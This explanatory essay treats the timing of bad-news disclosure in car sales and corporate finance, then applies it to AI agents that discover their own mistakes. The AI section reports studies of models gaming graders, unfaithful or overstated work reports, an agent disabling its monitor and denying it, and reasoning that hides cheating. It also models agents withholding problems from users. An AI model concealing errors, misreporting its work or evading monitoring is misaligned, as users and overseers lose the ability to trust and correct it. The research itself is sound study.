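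The receivers are deciding when to adopt a new technology, such as a medical treatment. Adoption is irreversible, and its results provide evidence about whether the technology is good. Each person would like to wait and learn from the others, but if everybody waits, there is little to learn. A designer controls when the evidence comes out but cannot fake it.

Bad news would stop people who are optimistic enough to adopt without further evidence from making a mistake. Good news would only lead them to adopt sooner. The designer therefore does less harm by delaying good news than by delaying bad news. Delaying good news also gives people less reason to wait, since they can no longer expect to hear it early.

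The policy also changes what people infer when nothing has been published. Suppose they initially put the chance that the technology is good at 70 percent. Enough of them have now adopted it that a good technology would have been proven good with probability 63 percent, and a bad one proven bad with probability 39 percent. If the designer publishes all news immediately and none has appeared, their estimate falls to 59 percent and they become more hesitant. If she publishes bad news immediately but not good news, the absence of news raises their estimate to 79 percent. People then adopt sooner, which produces both good and bad news faster, and the bad news protects those who have not yet adopted.

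Knoepfle and Salmi prove that everyone is at least as well off under this policy as under immediate disclosure of everything. They compare it with clinical trials in which researchers must report harmful effects promptly but publish evidence of benefits only at the end of a set period.

This policy requires both commitment and good intentions. A seller who cares only about the buyers' average estimate gains nothing on average from any schedule, so he has no reason to choose this one even if he can commit to it. A well-meaning designer who had good news would want to release it immediately, because everyone still waiting would benefit from adopting at once. People would foresee this and wait for the news, so the publication date has to be binding.

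## What company data and experiments show

Researchers who want to measure delay are in the same position as the car buyer. They can see when a company announced bad news, but not when its manager learned it. A company that warns investors in the last week of a quarter may have known for two months or found out the day before.

IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011) describes research on American companies that expected to miss analysts' earnings forecasts. Companies that admitted this in the last few weeks of the quarter were 45 times more likely to face shareholder lawsuits than those that did so in the first few weeks. Dain Donelson, one of the researchers, conceded that "we can't observe when the company got the bad news". Shareholders may sue companies that disclose late because they delayed, but problems that surface late in a quarter may also be more serious, so a ratio this large is hard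 to attribute to timing alone.

Researchers have therefore looked for signs of delay in share prices, in other investors' trades, in the order of announcements within an industry, and in how often companies say nothing.

### Price reactions to good and bad news

Suppose a company receives one piece of news a month, each worth 1 percent of its share price, up or down. If the manager releases good news immediately but saves up bad news for three months, a good announcement raises the price by 1 percent and a bad one can lower it by 3 percent. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, used this reasoning to test for delay. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to bad news than to good, and concluded that managers on average delay bad news.

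According to *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, the study examined announcements of dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and tested four competing explanations before reaching this conclusion. The study also found that the difference between the two reactions shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, an American rule of 2000 that stopped companies from giving news to selected investors first.

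That last finding has two possible explanations. The rule may have made managers release bad news sooner, or it may have stopped companies from leaking good news. Such leaks would have raised share prices before the announcement, so the announcement would have had little effect. Once the leaks stopped, reactions to good news would have grown, even if managers still held bad news for just as long. Part of the original difference may therefore have come from leaks of good news.

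The result also fits the basic timing theory less well than it seems. In the garage example, buyers' offers have already fallen by the time a seller shows a bad report. So if prices drop sharply on bad news, either something else brought the news out or investors had not lowered the price enough while the company stayed silent. A deadline could force the news out, as it did when every car seller had to show his report at hour 20. Companies face similar deadlines when they publish their earnings.

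*The Effect of News* questions the assumption that investors can work out what a company has not yet disclosed. If they can't, prices may fall sharply on bad news for reasons unrelated to how long the manager held it. Reactions to bad news would also be stronger if a manager warned investors only about large shortfalls, even if he issued every warning immediately.

Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, used short selling as a sign of hidden bad news. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, betting that the price will fall. If a company has more short selling than its other characteristics would explain, short sellers may have found bad news that its manager also has. Bao and colleagues found that companies with more of this unexplained short selling disclosed less bad news, which suggests that managers were withholding it. Managers facing a higher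 risk of lawsuits withheld less. This method avoids having to interpret price reactions, but short sellers may simply prefer to bet against secretive companies.

### Warnings that follow other warnings

Acharya and colleagues theorized that one company's bad news leads others to disclose what they are hiding, and they cited Tse and Tucker's 2007 finding on earnings warnings as support. In *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings* (2010), Tse and Tucker instead argued that managers want to warn investors soon after other companies in their industry do, so that the shortfall looks like the industry's fault and not their own.

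Tse and Tucker used duration analysis, which estimates how likely a company that has not yet issued a warning is to issue one in the next interval, and how that chance changes after a competitor issues one. They found that companies issued warnings sooner once a competitor had. They then tested two other explanations for the clustering: that the same economic shock had hit all the companies, and that one company's warning had changed what investors thought of the others. They concluded that neither was the main cause and that most of the clustering was herding.

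If they are right, clusters of warnings are evidence that managers time bad news strategically, but not evidence for the reason Acharya and colleagues proposed. The two motives are hard to separate because a competitor's warning lowers a silent company's share price and gives its manager an excuse on the same day. A better test would compare warnings caused by industry-wide trouble with those caused by one company's mistakes. Only the industry-wide warnings give other managers much of an excuse, but they also lower the share prices of those managers' companies more, so the test would still need an accurate measure of the price effect.

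Cao and Wang (2021), in *Waiting and following*, found similar behavior in China, where companies schedule their annual report dates in advance. Companies waited for others in the same industry and followed them. Doubt about whether a company has any evidence can play only a small part here, as with the earnings announcements that Back and colleagues studied.

### Estimating concealment from silence

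The studies so far suggest that managers hold back bad news, but they don't show how often. To estimate that, economists start with a model of disclosure and look for the probability that a manager is informed that would produce the amount of silence they observe.

Marinovic (2020), in *Estimating Disclosure Models*, explains the simplest version, which uses the one-shot model and assumes that managers' news follows a bell curve. The less likely managers are to be informed, the more often they are silent. Each frequency of silence corresponds to exactly one probability of being informed, whatever the average and spread of the news. Researchers can use that probability to calculate the disclosure threshold and the share of informed managers whose news falls below it.

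| How often managers are silent | Informed probability | Share of informed managers who withhold | Share of silent managers who are informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 20% | 60% |
| 46% | 76% | 29% | 47% |
| 70% | 49% | 39% | 28% |

Frequent silence implies that managers often have nothing to disclose, so a silent manager is less likely to be withholding something. Investors are therefore less suspicious, and informed managers can withhold more without standing out.

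The estimated share of silences that hide news depends on the assumed distribution. If news were evenly spread, as in the garage example, managers who were silent 46 percent of the time would be hiding something in 54 percent of those silences, instead of 47 percent.

Estimates of how often managers are informed depend partly on whether disclosure is costly. *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research* (Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic, 2022) shows that if the cost is unknown, the frequency of silence only sets limits on the probability that managers are informed. If managers disclose 54 percent of the time, they must be informed at least that often. But they might be informed exactly that often and disclose everything, or be informed nearly all the time and hide bad news because disclosing it is costly.

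Researchers can estimate the cost of disclosure from the values that senders disclose and the overall average. Suppose half of all car sellers show reports, which average 0.67, while all cars average 0.50. The silent sellers' cars must then average 0.33. The cost to a seller at the threshold is the value of the worst report shown minus 0.33, so disclosure costs nothing if that report is also worth 0.33. For companies, researchers can calculate the overall average from the earnings that all of them eventually publish. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it relies heavily on the lowest disclosed value, which a single mistaken forecast could change.

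### Two estimates of how often managers hide news

Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, applied a more elaborate model to annual earnings forecasts. They estimated that managers are unable to disclose 35 percent of the time, which in the model means they have no information. They also estimated that managers who have information withhold it 17 percent of the time, and that when managers are silent, they have information 24 percent of the time.

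These figures describe the same behavior. Managers are informed 65 percent of the time and withhold what they know in 17 percent of those cases, or 11 percent of the time overall. They are uninformed the other 35 percent of the time, so they are silent 46 percent of the time in total. Managers are therefore withholding information in about 24 percent of the cases in which they are silent (11 out of 46).

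Under the one-shot model, 46 percent silence would imply that 29 percent of informed managers withhold and that 47 percent of silent managers are informed. The 2020 model gives lower figures because it uses more than the frequency of silence. It allows for reasons to disclose or stay silent that have nothing to do with the share price, some of which vary at random from year to year. If disclosure has a benefit of its own, informed managers withhold less, so uninformed managers must account for more of the silence.

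The distribution of disclosed forecasts helps measure how much managers care about the share price. If they ignored it, their forecasts would be as likely to fall below investors' expectations as above them. The more they care, the more bad forecasts they will withhold. According to Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic's primer, managers' forecasts are tilted toward good news compared with the earnings companies later report.

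Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022) estimated much more concealment in *The dynamics of concealment*, using forecasts from about 5,000 American companies with an average of five years of data each. They found that managers know more than investors about half the time, companies conceal information about 40 percent of the time, and 80 percent of companies manage information strategically.

The 40 percent figure makes most sense as a share of the occasions when managers are informed. If it were a share of all occasions, managers who were informed half the time would disclose only about 10 percent of the time. The comparable figure in the earlier paper is therefore the 17 percent. The 80 percent is a share of companies, and a company can behave strategically while disclosing most of what its manager knows.

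The 2022 model leaves out the random costs and benefits of disclosure, so an informed manager has fewer innocent reasons to stay silent. It also assumes that managers care about future share prices. Since a manager who is informed this year is likely to be informed next year, disclosing now makes investors more suspicious of any later silence.

In an illustration from Marinovic's slides, a manager who is informed this year has an 80 percent chance of being informed next year, and an uninformed one has a 50 percent chance. Suppose investors start this year 80 percent sure that a manager is informed. If he discloses, they will still be 80 percent sure next year, and the one-shot model puts next year's share price, if he is silent then, at 0.64 standard deviations below average. If he stays silent this year, they will be only about 65 percent sure next year, and the share price if he is silent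 again will be 0.42 standard deviations below average. He therefore has a reason to hide even some news that would raise today's share price.

In Kremer and colleagues' random-walk model, concern for future prices makes managers disclose more. Investors learn from a disclosure where the company's value will start from next time, but nothing about whether the manager will be informed. In the 2022 model, investors do learn something about this from a disclosure, so concern for future prices makes managers disclose less.

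Part of the gap between 17 and 40 percent may also arise because the samples differ in how often companies forecast. If managers are informed half the time and conceal 40 percent of what they know, they are silent about 70 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent in the earlier estimates. The one-shot model produces nearly the same figures as the 2022 paper when silence is that common.

Neither paper measures how many weeks managers hold bad news. In both models, companies publish their actual earnings at the end of each period, so hiding a forecast delays the news until then. Withholding makes investors modestly more uncertain about earnings, by 3 percent in the 2020 paper's estimates and just under 8 percent in the 2022 paper's. Investors also seem to deter some concealment by marking down silent companies. In the 2020 estimates, this reduces strategic withholding by a third.

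### Other reasons for bad news to come late

A manager who suspects that a large customer is about to leave may spend three weeks making sure before he tells investors. If bad news needs more checking than good news, it will come out later even if nobody wants to hide it. Investors who know this will lower the share price during the silence, just as they would if they suspected him of hiding something. Researchers therefore cannot tell from prices and announcement dates alone whether a manager was checking bad news or hiding it.

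Delay should depend on a manager's incentives if it is strategic, but checking a result should take as long for a manager about to sell his shares as for one who has none to sell. Bao and colleagues find that managers withhold less when lawsuits are more likely, which is hard to explain if delay comes only from checking. However, checking can itself be strategic, because a manager decides how thoroughly to check and may ask for a second opinion on bad results while accepting good ones at once.

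Optimism could also tilt forecasts toward good news, because a manager who expects sales to recover next month may not think he has any bad news. Researchers need later earnings to distinguish optimism from selective disclosure. If managers are accurate but selective, the forecasts they publish should be right on average, and companies that publish nothing should do worse. If managers are too optimistic, their published forecasts should turn out too high.

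Startupbusiness' *The paradox of transparency* cites a 2026 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, which found that even high-performing managers tend to report bad news late. These managers usually forecast earnings more accurately, so poor forecasting probably does not explain their delays. They may still be overconfident that they can fix a problem before anyone needs to know.

Lawyers can speed up or delay disclosure. They may advise a company to warn investors early, because damages grow the longer the concealment lasts, or to wait until every statement can be safely defended in court. The lawsuit research that IR Impact described suggests that early warnings are safer, and Bao and colleagues' result suggests that managers act on this. But legal review could still add days or weeks to announcements that a manager has already decided to make.

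Innocent delay was also hard to rule out in the political scandals that Gratton and colleagues studied. The company data seem to show only that incentives affect whether and when bad news comes out. Nobody has established how much of the delay is strategic, because that would require records of when managers learned the news. Experimenters avoid this problem because they decide when each sender learns.

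### People trust silence too much

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the simplest case, in which receivers know that the sender is informed. A computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. According to the unraveling argument, senders should report everything above 1, and receivers should guess 1 when they hear nothing.

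In a working paper first released in 2015, Jin and colleagues studied 324 participants over 45 rounds. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90 percent of the time and a 3 more than 80 percent of the time, but they reported a 2 only 45 percent of the time. When receivers heard nothing and never learned the true number, their guesses averaged about 2.3, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by keeping quiet. Senders understood this, and on average they correctly estimated how receivers reacted to silence.

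The receivers made the larger mistakes. They knew that silent senders tended to have low numbers, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so their guesses after silence were too high. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, they guessed 3.4 on average after silence, when the true average was 2.6. Their errors cost them about a tenth of what they could have earned, and raising the stakes tenfold made no clear difference.

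Immediate feedback helped receivers. When they learned the true number after every round, they guessed lower, and in the last 15 rounds their guesses after silence were almost right. Senders responded by reporting more. Without feedback, receivers improved little, even if they had played as senders in some rounds.

Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive the receivers were. A fully naive receiver learns nothing from silence, and so still thinks all five numbers are equally likely. Without feedback, receivers' guesses fitted a mixture of correct and naive beliefs, with a weight of between 3 and 59 percent on the naive part. With feedback, the upper limit fell to 14 percent. These ranges are wide because receivers could guess only in steps of one half, so many beliefs would lead to the same guess.

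### What trusting buyers do to the delay

Jin and colleagues suggest that people get little feedback in markets where they buy rarely, such as those for cars and houses. In the garage example, we can calculate how much longer bad reports would stay hidden if buyers were partly naive. We assume buyers put 20 percent weight on 0.5, the estimate they would have if silence meant nothing, and 80 percent on the correct estimate. As before, reports take 10 hours to arrive on average.

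| Value of the report | Earliest disclosure if buyers read silence correctly | Earliest disclosure if buyers are 20 percent naive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Hour 8 | Hour 10 |
| 0.3 | Hour 17 | Hour 22 |
| 0.2 | Hour 28 | Hour 43 |
| 0.1 | Hour 44 | Never |

A little naivety among buyers hardly affects mildly bad news but keeps the worst news hidden for good. Even when buyers are certain that the seller has a report, their offers never fall below 0.17, so he never discloses anything worse. In dollars, buyers keep offering silent sellers about $5,670 for cars that are worth $4,830 on average. When buyers estimate correctly, bad news stays hidden forever only if they can never be sure that the seller is informed.

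Naivety would also affect the estimates from company data, which assume that investors interpret silence correctly. Suppose news is evenly spread and managers are silent 46 percent of the time. If investors are 20 percent naive, 61 percent of silent managers are hiding something, compared with 54 percent if investors are not naive at all. This error is probably smaller for companies than for used cars, because investors see earnings soon afterwards and can learn from their mistakes.

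### Experiments in which the sender may know nothing

Unlike the senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment, sellers in King and Wallin's *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown* (1991) might stay silent because they had nothing to disclose. Each seller owned an asset and only sometimes received private information about its value, which the seller could disclose before investors bid. When investors did not know whether a seller was informed, sellers disclosed only some of their information, as the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon predicts. In similar experiments where investors knew that the seller was informed, the results supported the prediction of full disclosure.

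This is good evidence that doubt about whether the sender is informed makes partial disclosure possible. But Jin and colleagues point out that bidding in an auction introduces its own biases, which may also affect what sellers disclose. The seller also made a single decision, so the experiment could not test how long sellers withhold bad news or whether bidders become more suspicious of silence over time.

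Dong and Huang (2026) designed an experiment on timing in *An Experimental Study of Dynamic Disclosure Games*. They registered it in March 2026 and plan to divide 360 participants equally among six treatments. Two of the treatments have a single stage and vary how often the sender gets evidence. The sender draws a ball from an urn of 100, and a white ball means he has no evidence. One urn has 70 white balls, 15 green and 15 red, and the other has 30 white, 35 green and 35 red. If green means a value of 100 and red a value of 0, receivers who hear nothing should guess about 41 with the first urn and 23 with the second.

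Two more treatments let the sender disclose at either of two stages. In one, he first draws from an urn with 70 green balls and 30 white. He draws again only if he gets green, this time from an urn with equal numbers of green and red balls. If he shows the first green ball early, the receiver knows that he will draw a second, and if he then says nothing about it, she can infer that it is red. If he had shown nothing, he might have drawn a white ball and had no evidence to show. Theory therefore predicts that early disclosure will hurt him, for a reason related to Guttman and colleagues' point about a possible second report.

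In the other two-stage treatment, the sender draws from both urns regardless of what the first ball shows. The last two treatments use the same pairs of urns but give the sender only one opportunity to disclose, so that Dong and Huang can separate the effect of timing from that of the evidence.

Dong and Huang plan to treat any early disclosure as a departure from the theory, which predicts none. This is a weak test, because some participants will press the wrong button or misunderstand the game. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, a few senders hid a 4 or a 5 even though reporting it would clearly have earned them more. Comparing receivers' guesses after silence across treatments would be more informative. With 60 participants in each treatment, Dong and Huang expect to detect differences of about 12 points out of 100. They scheduled the experiment for March 30 to April 30, 2026, but the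 registry lists no data or papers from it.

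## AI agents that find a problem during a long task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands, editing files and reading the results, often for hours without supervision. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday a company gives one the two-day job of moving all customer accounts into a new database and rewriting the programs that use them. In the afternoon the agent writes a script to copy the accounts, and it builds everything else on the copied data. At midnight it looks at a few records and finds that the script left out every refund. About four fifths of the work will have to be redone. The user is asleep and expects a report at 9 a.m. on Wednesday.

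In the theory's terms, the agent is the sender, the user is the receiver, and midnight is the arrival time, which the user did not observe. The agent can report the problem at once, report it later or leave it out. But the theory applies only if the agent gains from looking good, can withhold evidence but not fake it, and finds the problem at a time the user cannot observe. The user must also draw the right conclusion from silence. These conditions are less likely to hold for agents than for car sellers.

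### What an agent gains from looking good

A car seller wants money, whereas an agent's motives depend largely on its training. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work and the model learns to do whatever scores well. If work that looks finished scores well, the model may learn to pursue the grader's approval rather than what its developers or users want.

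Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when trained on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when trained on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

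The two copies differed only in the documents, so this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the difference. But the run included no safety training, so the percentages do not show how often a released product would break a promise. *Why do models task game* reports a similar effect in another model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, whose tendency to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

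Some models, then, gain from looking good, but what they treat as looking good depends on what they have learned about graders. If graders rewarded prompt admissions, an agent they trained would gain by reporting the missing refunds at midnight.

The theory also assumes that the sender cares about the receiver's opinion throughout, but a grader may score an agent's work only once, at the end. An agent that cared only about the final score would lose nothing by waiting until Wednesday morning to report the problem, unless the user could have helped improve the result before then.

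### Reports that may be false

Unlike the car seller, who cannot rewrite the mechanic's report, an agent writes its own report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. They also studied 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected when a user challenged them, and found that 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one and the new one had not yet started.

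An unfaithful claim is not necessarily a lie, because the agent may have misread its own results. But agents do sometimes deny what they have done. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent weakened a safety monitor and then denied it.

The theory can still hold when there is some misreporting. If every agent ends its report with "all done", whether or not it has found a problem, a user who knows this learns no more from the words than from silence. The earlier results then apply, with "all done" in place of silence. The results fail if the user believes the words, because an agent could then raise her opinion of the work by lying.

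The user may also have more reliable evidence than the report, because the software that runs the agent usually keeps a log of the agent's commands and their results. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares a report with this log. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60 percent when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

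A check like this makes lying riskier than leaving something out. The detector examines the claims in a report, so it could miss the refunds if the agent never mentioned the copied accounts. An agent under this check would be closer to the sender in the theory, who can withhold information but not fake it.

### Whether the hour of discovery is hidden

The agent's log would show that it opened the customer records at midnight. The agent may also have written "the refunds are missing" in its reasoning, the text that many models produce before they act. These entries could be evidence of when the agent learned of the problem if the software running the agent dates them and the agent cannot alter them.

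Somebody still has to find the entry, and Yang and colleagues note that developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) points out that evidence of a silent error may be in the log or the changed files rather than in the final reply.

Automated tools cannot yet reliably find mistakes in long logs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models, since superseded, to find the first mistake in each of a large set of agents' runs. The best score was 27 percent for software engineering and 32 percent for other computer tasks. A small model they trained for the purpose did better. Finding when an agent noticed its mistake is a different task, and the log may not be enough for it, because a log can show that the agent opened a record but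 not that the agent understood what was wrong.

An agent's written reasoning would show when it found a problem if the reasoning were complete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases but took actions aimed at pleasing it in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least some cases they must have done this without mentioning the grader.

Training can widen this gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, that put pressure on a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating fell by 61 percent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs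 are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before.

Google measured deliberate shortcuts, not mistakes that a model discovers later. But penalizing an agent in training for writing "the refunds are missing" could remove the best record of when the agent found out, without making the agent tell the user any sooner.

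### Whether users suspect silence

A user can draw the right conclusion from an agent's silence only if they know how likely the agent is to have found a problem by that hour. Few users could have learned this, because they seldom discover what a silent agent had found.

In the cases Yang and colleagues describe, users often became suspicious only when something visibly failed. One restarted a server and saw the same error the agent had reported fixing. Another questioned the word "done" because the website still showed a conflict between two versions of the code. Yang and colleagues selected these cases because a user had objected, so the sample excludes users who never noticed a false report.

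*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. People looking at the output caught roughly 70 percent of the silent failures, while thousands of automatic tests and checks mostly showed nothing wrong. In the most dangerous cases, the language model had turned an error into a plausible story for the user. The paper covers only one system, but it shows that users can infer little from an absence of alarms.

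### What the theory would predict

Suppose nevertheless that all four premises hold. The results below are predictions, not findings about real agents.

Let v be the share of the work that the company can keep, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Agents check their early work at a random time, after 12 hours on average, and a check reveals v. The formula from the garage example then becomes

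earliest report = 24 · ln((1 − v)/v) hours after the start.

| Share of the work that can be kept | Earliest report |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | As soon as the agent knows |
| 40% | Monday, 7 p.m. |
| 30% | Tuesday, 5 a.m. |
| 20% | Tuesday, 6 p.m. |
| 10% | Not before the job ends |

Agents would therefore report mild problems sooner than severe ones. The agent in the example, which can save a fifth of its work, would wait 18 hours after finding the problem. If it could save less than 12 percent, it would not tell the user about the problem during the job.

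The agent would delay longer if the user trusted it a little. If the user gave 20 percent weight to the belief that silence means nothing, as the naive buyers did, the agent would keep the missing refunds hidden past Wednesday's handover.

The order from mild to severe also depends on the agent being able to show good news, such as matching totals in the old and new databases. If agents reported only serious problems, the agent could keep quiet until the end, as the car sellers could when their garage wrote reports only on serious faults.

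The same is nearly true if agents rarely check their work, because a silent agent may not have found a problem. Suppose only 24 percent of agents ever learned whether their early work was sound. The user's estimate for a silent agent would then never fall below 0.47, so an agent that could save only a fifth of its work would never report the problem.

Now suppose the company's automatic tests run at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, and the user can see that one has failed. The failure prompts most agents to check their early work, though it doesn't show how serious the problem is. The chance that an agent knows the state of its work jumps from 81 to 95 percent, and the user's estimate for a silent agent drops from 0.30 to 0.18. The agent with the missing refunds now does better by reporting them, so it reports them 13 hours earlier than it otherwise would have.

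About 49 percent of silent agents would report at that moment, compared with 4 percent in an ordinary hour. Just under half of these reports would come from agents that already knew of a problem and had been withholding it, and the rest from agents that had just learned of one. The burst resembles the clustering of disclosures after bad public news, but it is caused by a jump in the chance that the agent is informed.

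A scheduled review could produce a burst of reports just before it. If a supervisor will read the log at noon, an agent can benefit from staying silent until then. If the company also treats a problem more leniently when the agent reports it than when the supervisor finds it, the agent does best by reporting just before noon. The difference in treatment has to be large, though, because when other agents confess, an agent that stays silent looks better.

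If the review is only a general look at the project, the theory instead predicts that the agent will wait for the result and report the problem only if the result is disappointing, like the car seller waiting for the magazine.

### What studies have measured

The study by Rahman and colleagues covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, other computer tasks and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models then checked the agent's later reasoning for any sign that it had noticed. In 38.5 percent of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one. When it did, it was usually because an error message had appeared. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their mistake in only about one run in seven.

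Reports should therefore cluster after failed tests even if every agent reports a problem as soon as it notices one. A burst of reports at 5 a.m. would not show that any agent had been hiding a problem.

The environment also affects whether agents recover from a mistake. In software engineering, the agents' reasoning missed the first mistake in 76 percent of cases, but they still solved the task 72 percent of the time because tests caught errors the reasoning had overlooked. In other computer tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 percent.

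Asking an agent to recheck its work may not help much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of twenty related requests and found that the agents built later work on mistakes they had not noticed. When asked to review work, the agents could barely tell whether it was correct.

Noticing a problem does not guarantee a useful response. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that in 31 percent of runs, something flagged that the agent had gone off course, but no response undid the damage. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, comes closer to measuring timing because it distinguishes judging a situation in time from acting on that judgment. One system, Grok, had a large gap between the two. But the test covers opportunities to help the user, not the assistant's own mistakes.

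None of these studies measures the time between an agent's discovery and its report. Yang and colleagues compare agents' reports with their records. Rahman and colleagues record whether an agent noticed its mistake, but not when it told the user.

A study of delay could build on both. Researchers could plant a mistake early in a long task, then record the steps at which the agent first mentions it in its reasoning and first tells the user. They could also vary what the agent believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If agents took longer to report the mistake after noticing it when they believed the grader rewarded work that looked finished, the extra delay would be hard to explain as an oversight. The study would miss discoveries that the agent never mentions in its reasoning.

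### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward models for admitting faults. After giving its main answer, the model receives a separate request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed them. A different grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the main answer's score. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more by admitting it.

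OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. Most of these failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that has deceived one grader will usually find it easier to be honest with a second grader that judges its confession. A model may have only a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the first grader, so it does better to cheat. In the confession, it can simply show how it cheated. If that convinces the second grader more than half the time, honesty is more likely to be rewarded than another attempt to deceive.

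In one experiment, OpenAI used the same weak grader for a model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader in its answers, for example by writing a false word count after each sentence. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

This is encouraging evidence that models will admit faults, but it doesn't show how soon they will do so. Barak and colleagues describe confessions as retrospective, so in the database example the agent would be asked to confess on Wednesday morning, 33 hours after it discovered the problem.

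The company could ask for confessions during the job, but that would make it harder to keep the two scores separate. If the agent admits on Monday night that the refunds are missing, the user may stop the job or change the plan, and either could affect the final score. OpenAI's method avoids this because the model confesses after the main answer is complete.

### Other reasons for a late report

The most common innocent explanation for a late report is probably that the agent did not notice the problem sooner. An agent that first mentions the missing refunds on Tuesday evening may have discovered them that evening. If it opened the records at midnight but did not see what was wrong, a supervisor reading the log could easily mistake the oversight for concealment.

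An agent may also notice a problem and then lose track of it. The software around a coding agent often compresses the earlier part of a long session to save space. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* describes a case in which OpenAI's Codex forgot its previous edits after this kind of compression and started on a new plan. A note about the refunds could disappear in the same way. The theory doesn't cover this case, since its senders never forget their evidence.

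Interrupting the user also has drawbacks. She may not want a message at midnight about every doubtful step, and the job may stop while the agent waits for an answer. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a classification of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, has separate categories for agents that consult the user too little and too much. An agent might reasonably spend an hour confirming that the refunds are missing, or try to restore them before reporting anything. If the repair succeeds, the delay may have done no harm.

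Finally, the user may have told the agent not to stop until it had finished. A narrower instruction can have the same effect if the agent interprets it too broadly. In *OptionWorld*, some assistants that were not allowed to commit the user to anything acted as if they were not allowed to ask questions either. Self-imposed restrictions of various kinds accounted for 18.9 percent of the problems in that test.

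The right remedy depends on the explanation. If the agent overlooked or forgot the refunds, a stronger motive to be honest would not help. Better tests might not help if it was following an instruction to keep going.

### What each remedy would require

The easiest remedy is to let the agent report problems without stopping work. It could add the missing refunds to a list that the user reads in the morning, and interrupt her only if the next step would be hard to undo. This requires a clear rule about which problems justify an interruption. The list would also make late reports easier to interpret, because the agent could no longer say it delayed to avoid interrupting.

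Forced exposure requires a second program that reads the log and alerts the user. This limits the agent's discretion only over problems the program can recognize. If users relied on the program, they would become less suspicious when an agent reported nothing, which could lead agents to make fewer voluntary reports. If developers used the program's alerts to penalize what agents wrote in their reasoning, they would risk repeating the result in Google's report.

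Penalizing an agent for hiding a problem requires proof that it knew about the problem. The lost refunds would show only that it had made a mistake. If the agent expected the same penalty for an honest mistake, it would have little reason to admit one. The log might provide better evidence, for instance if the agent had quietly kept refunds out of its later tests.

A deadline that starts at the moment of discovery has the same weakness as the American rule on cyberattacks, because the agent largely controls when it starts. The software could avoid this by asking at fixed times which earlier steps the agent now doubts. If it asked every six hours, the first question after midnight would come at 3 a.m. The agent could still answer "none", so the company would need to check some answers against the log or against mistakes it had planted.

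Developers can also commit an agent to a reporting policy before it has any evidence, by training it to report problems promptly. Car buyers can't shape what a seller wants in this way. But Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model may follow a policy only while it believes that the grader rewards it, so developers would have to test the agent in situations where it believes that the grader doesn't reward prompt reporting.

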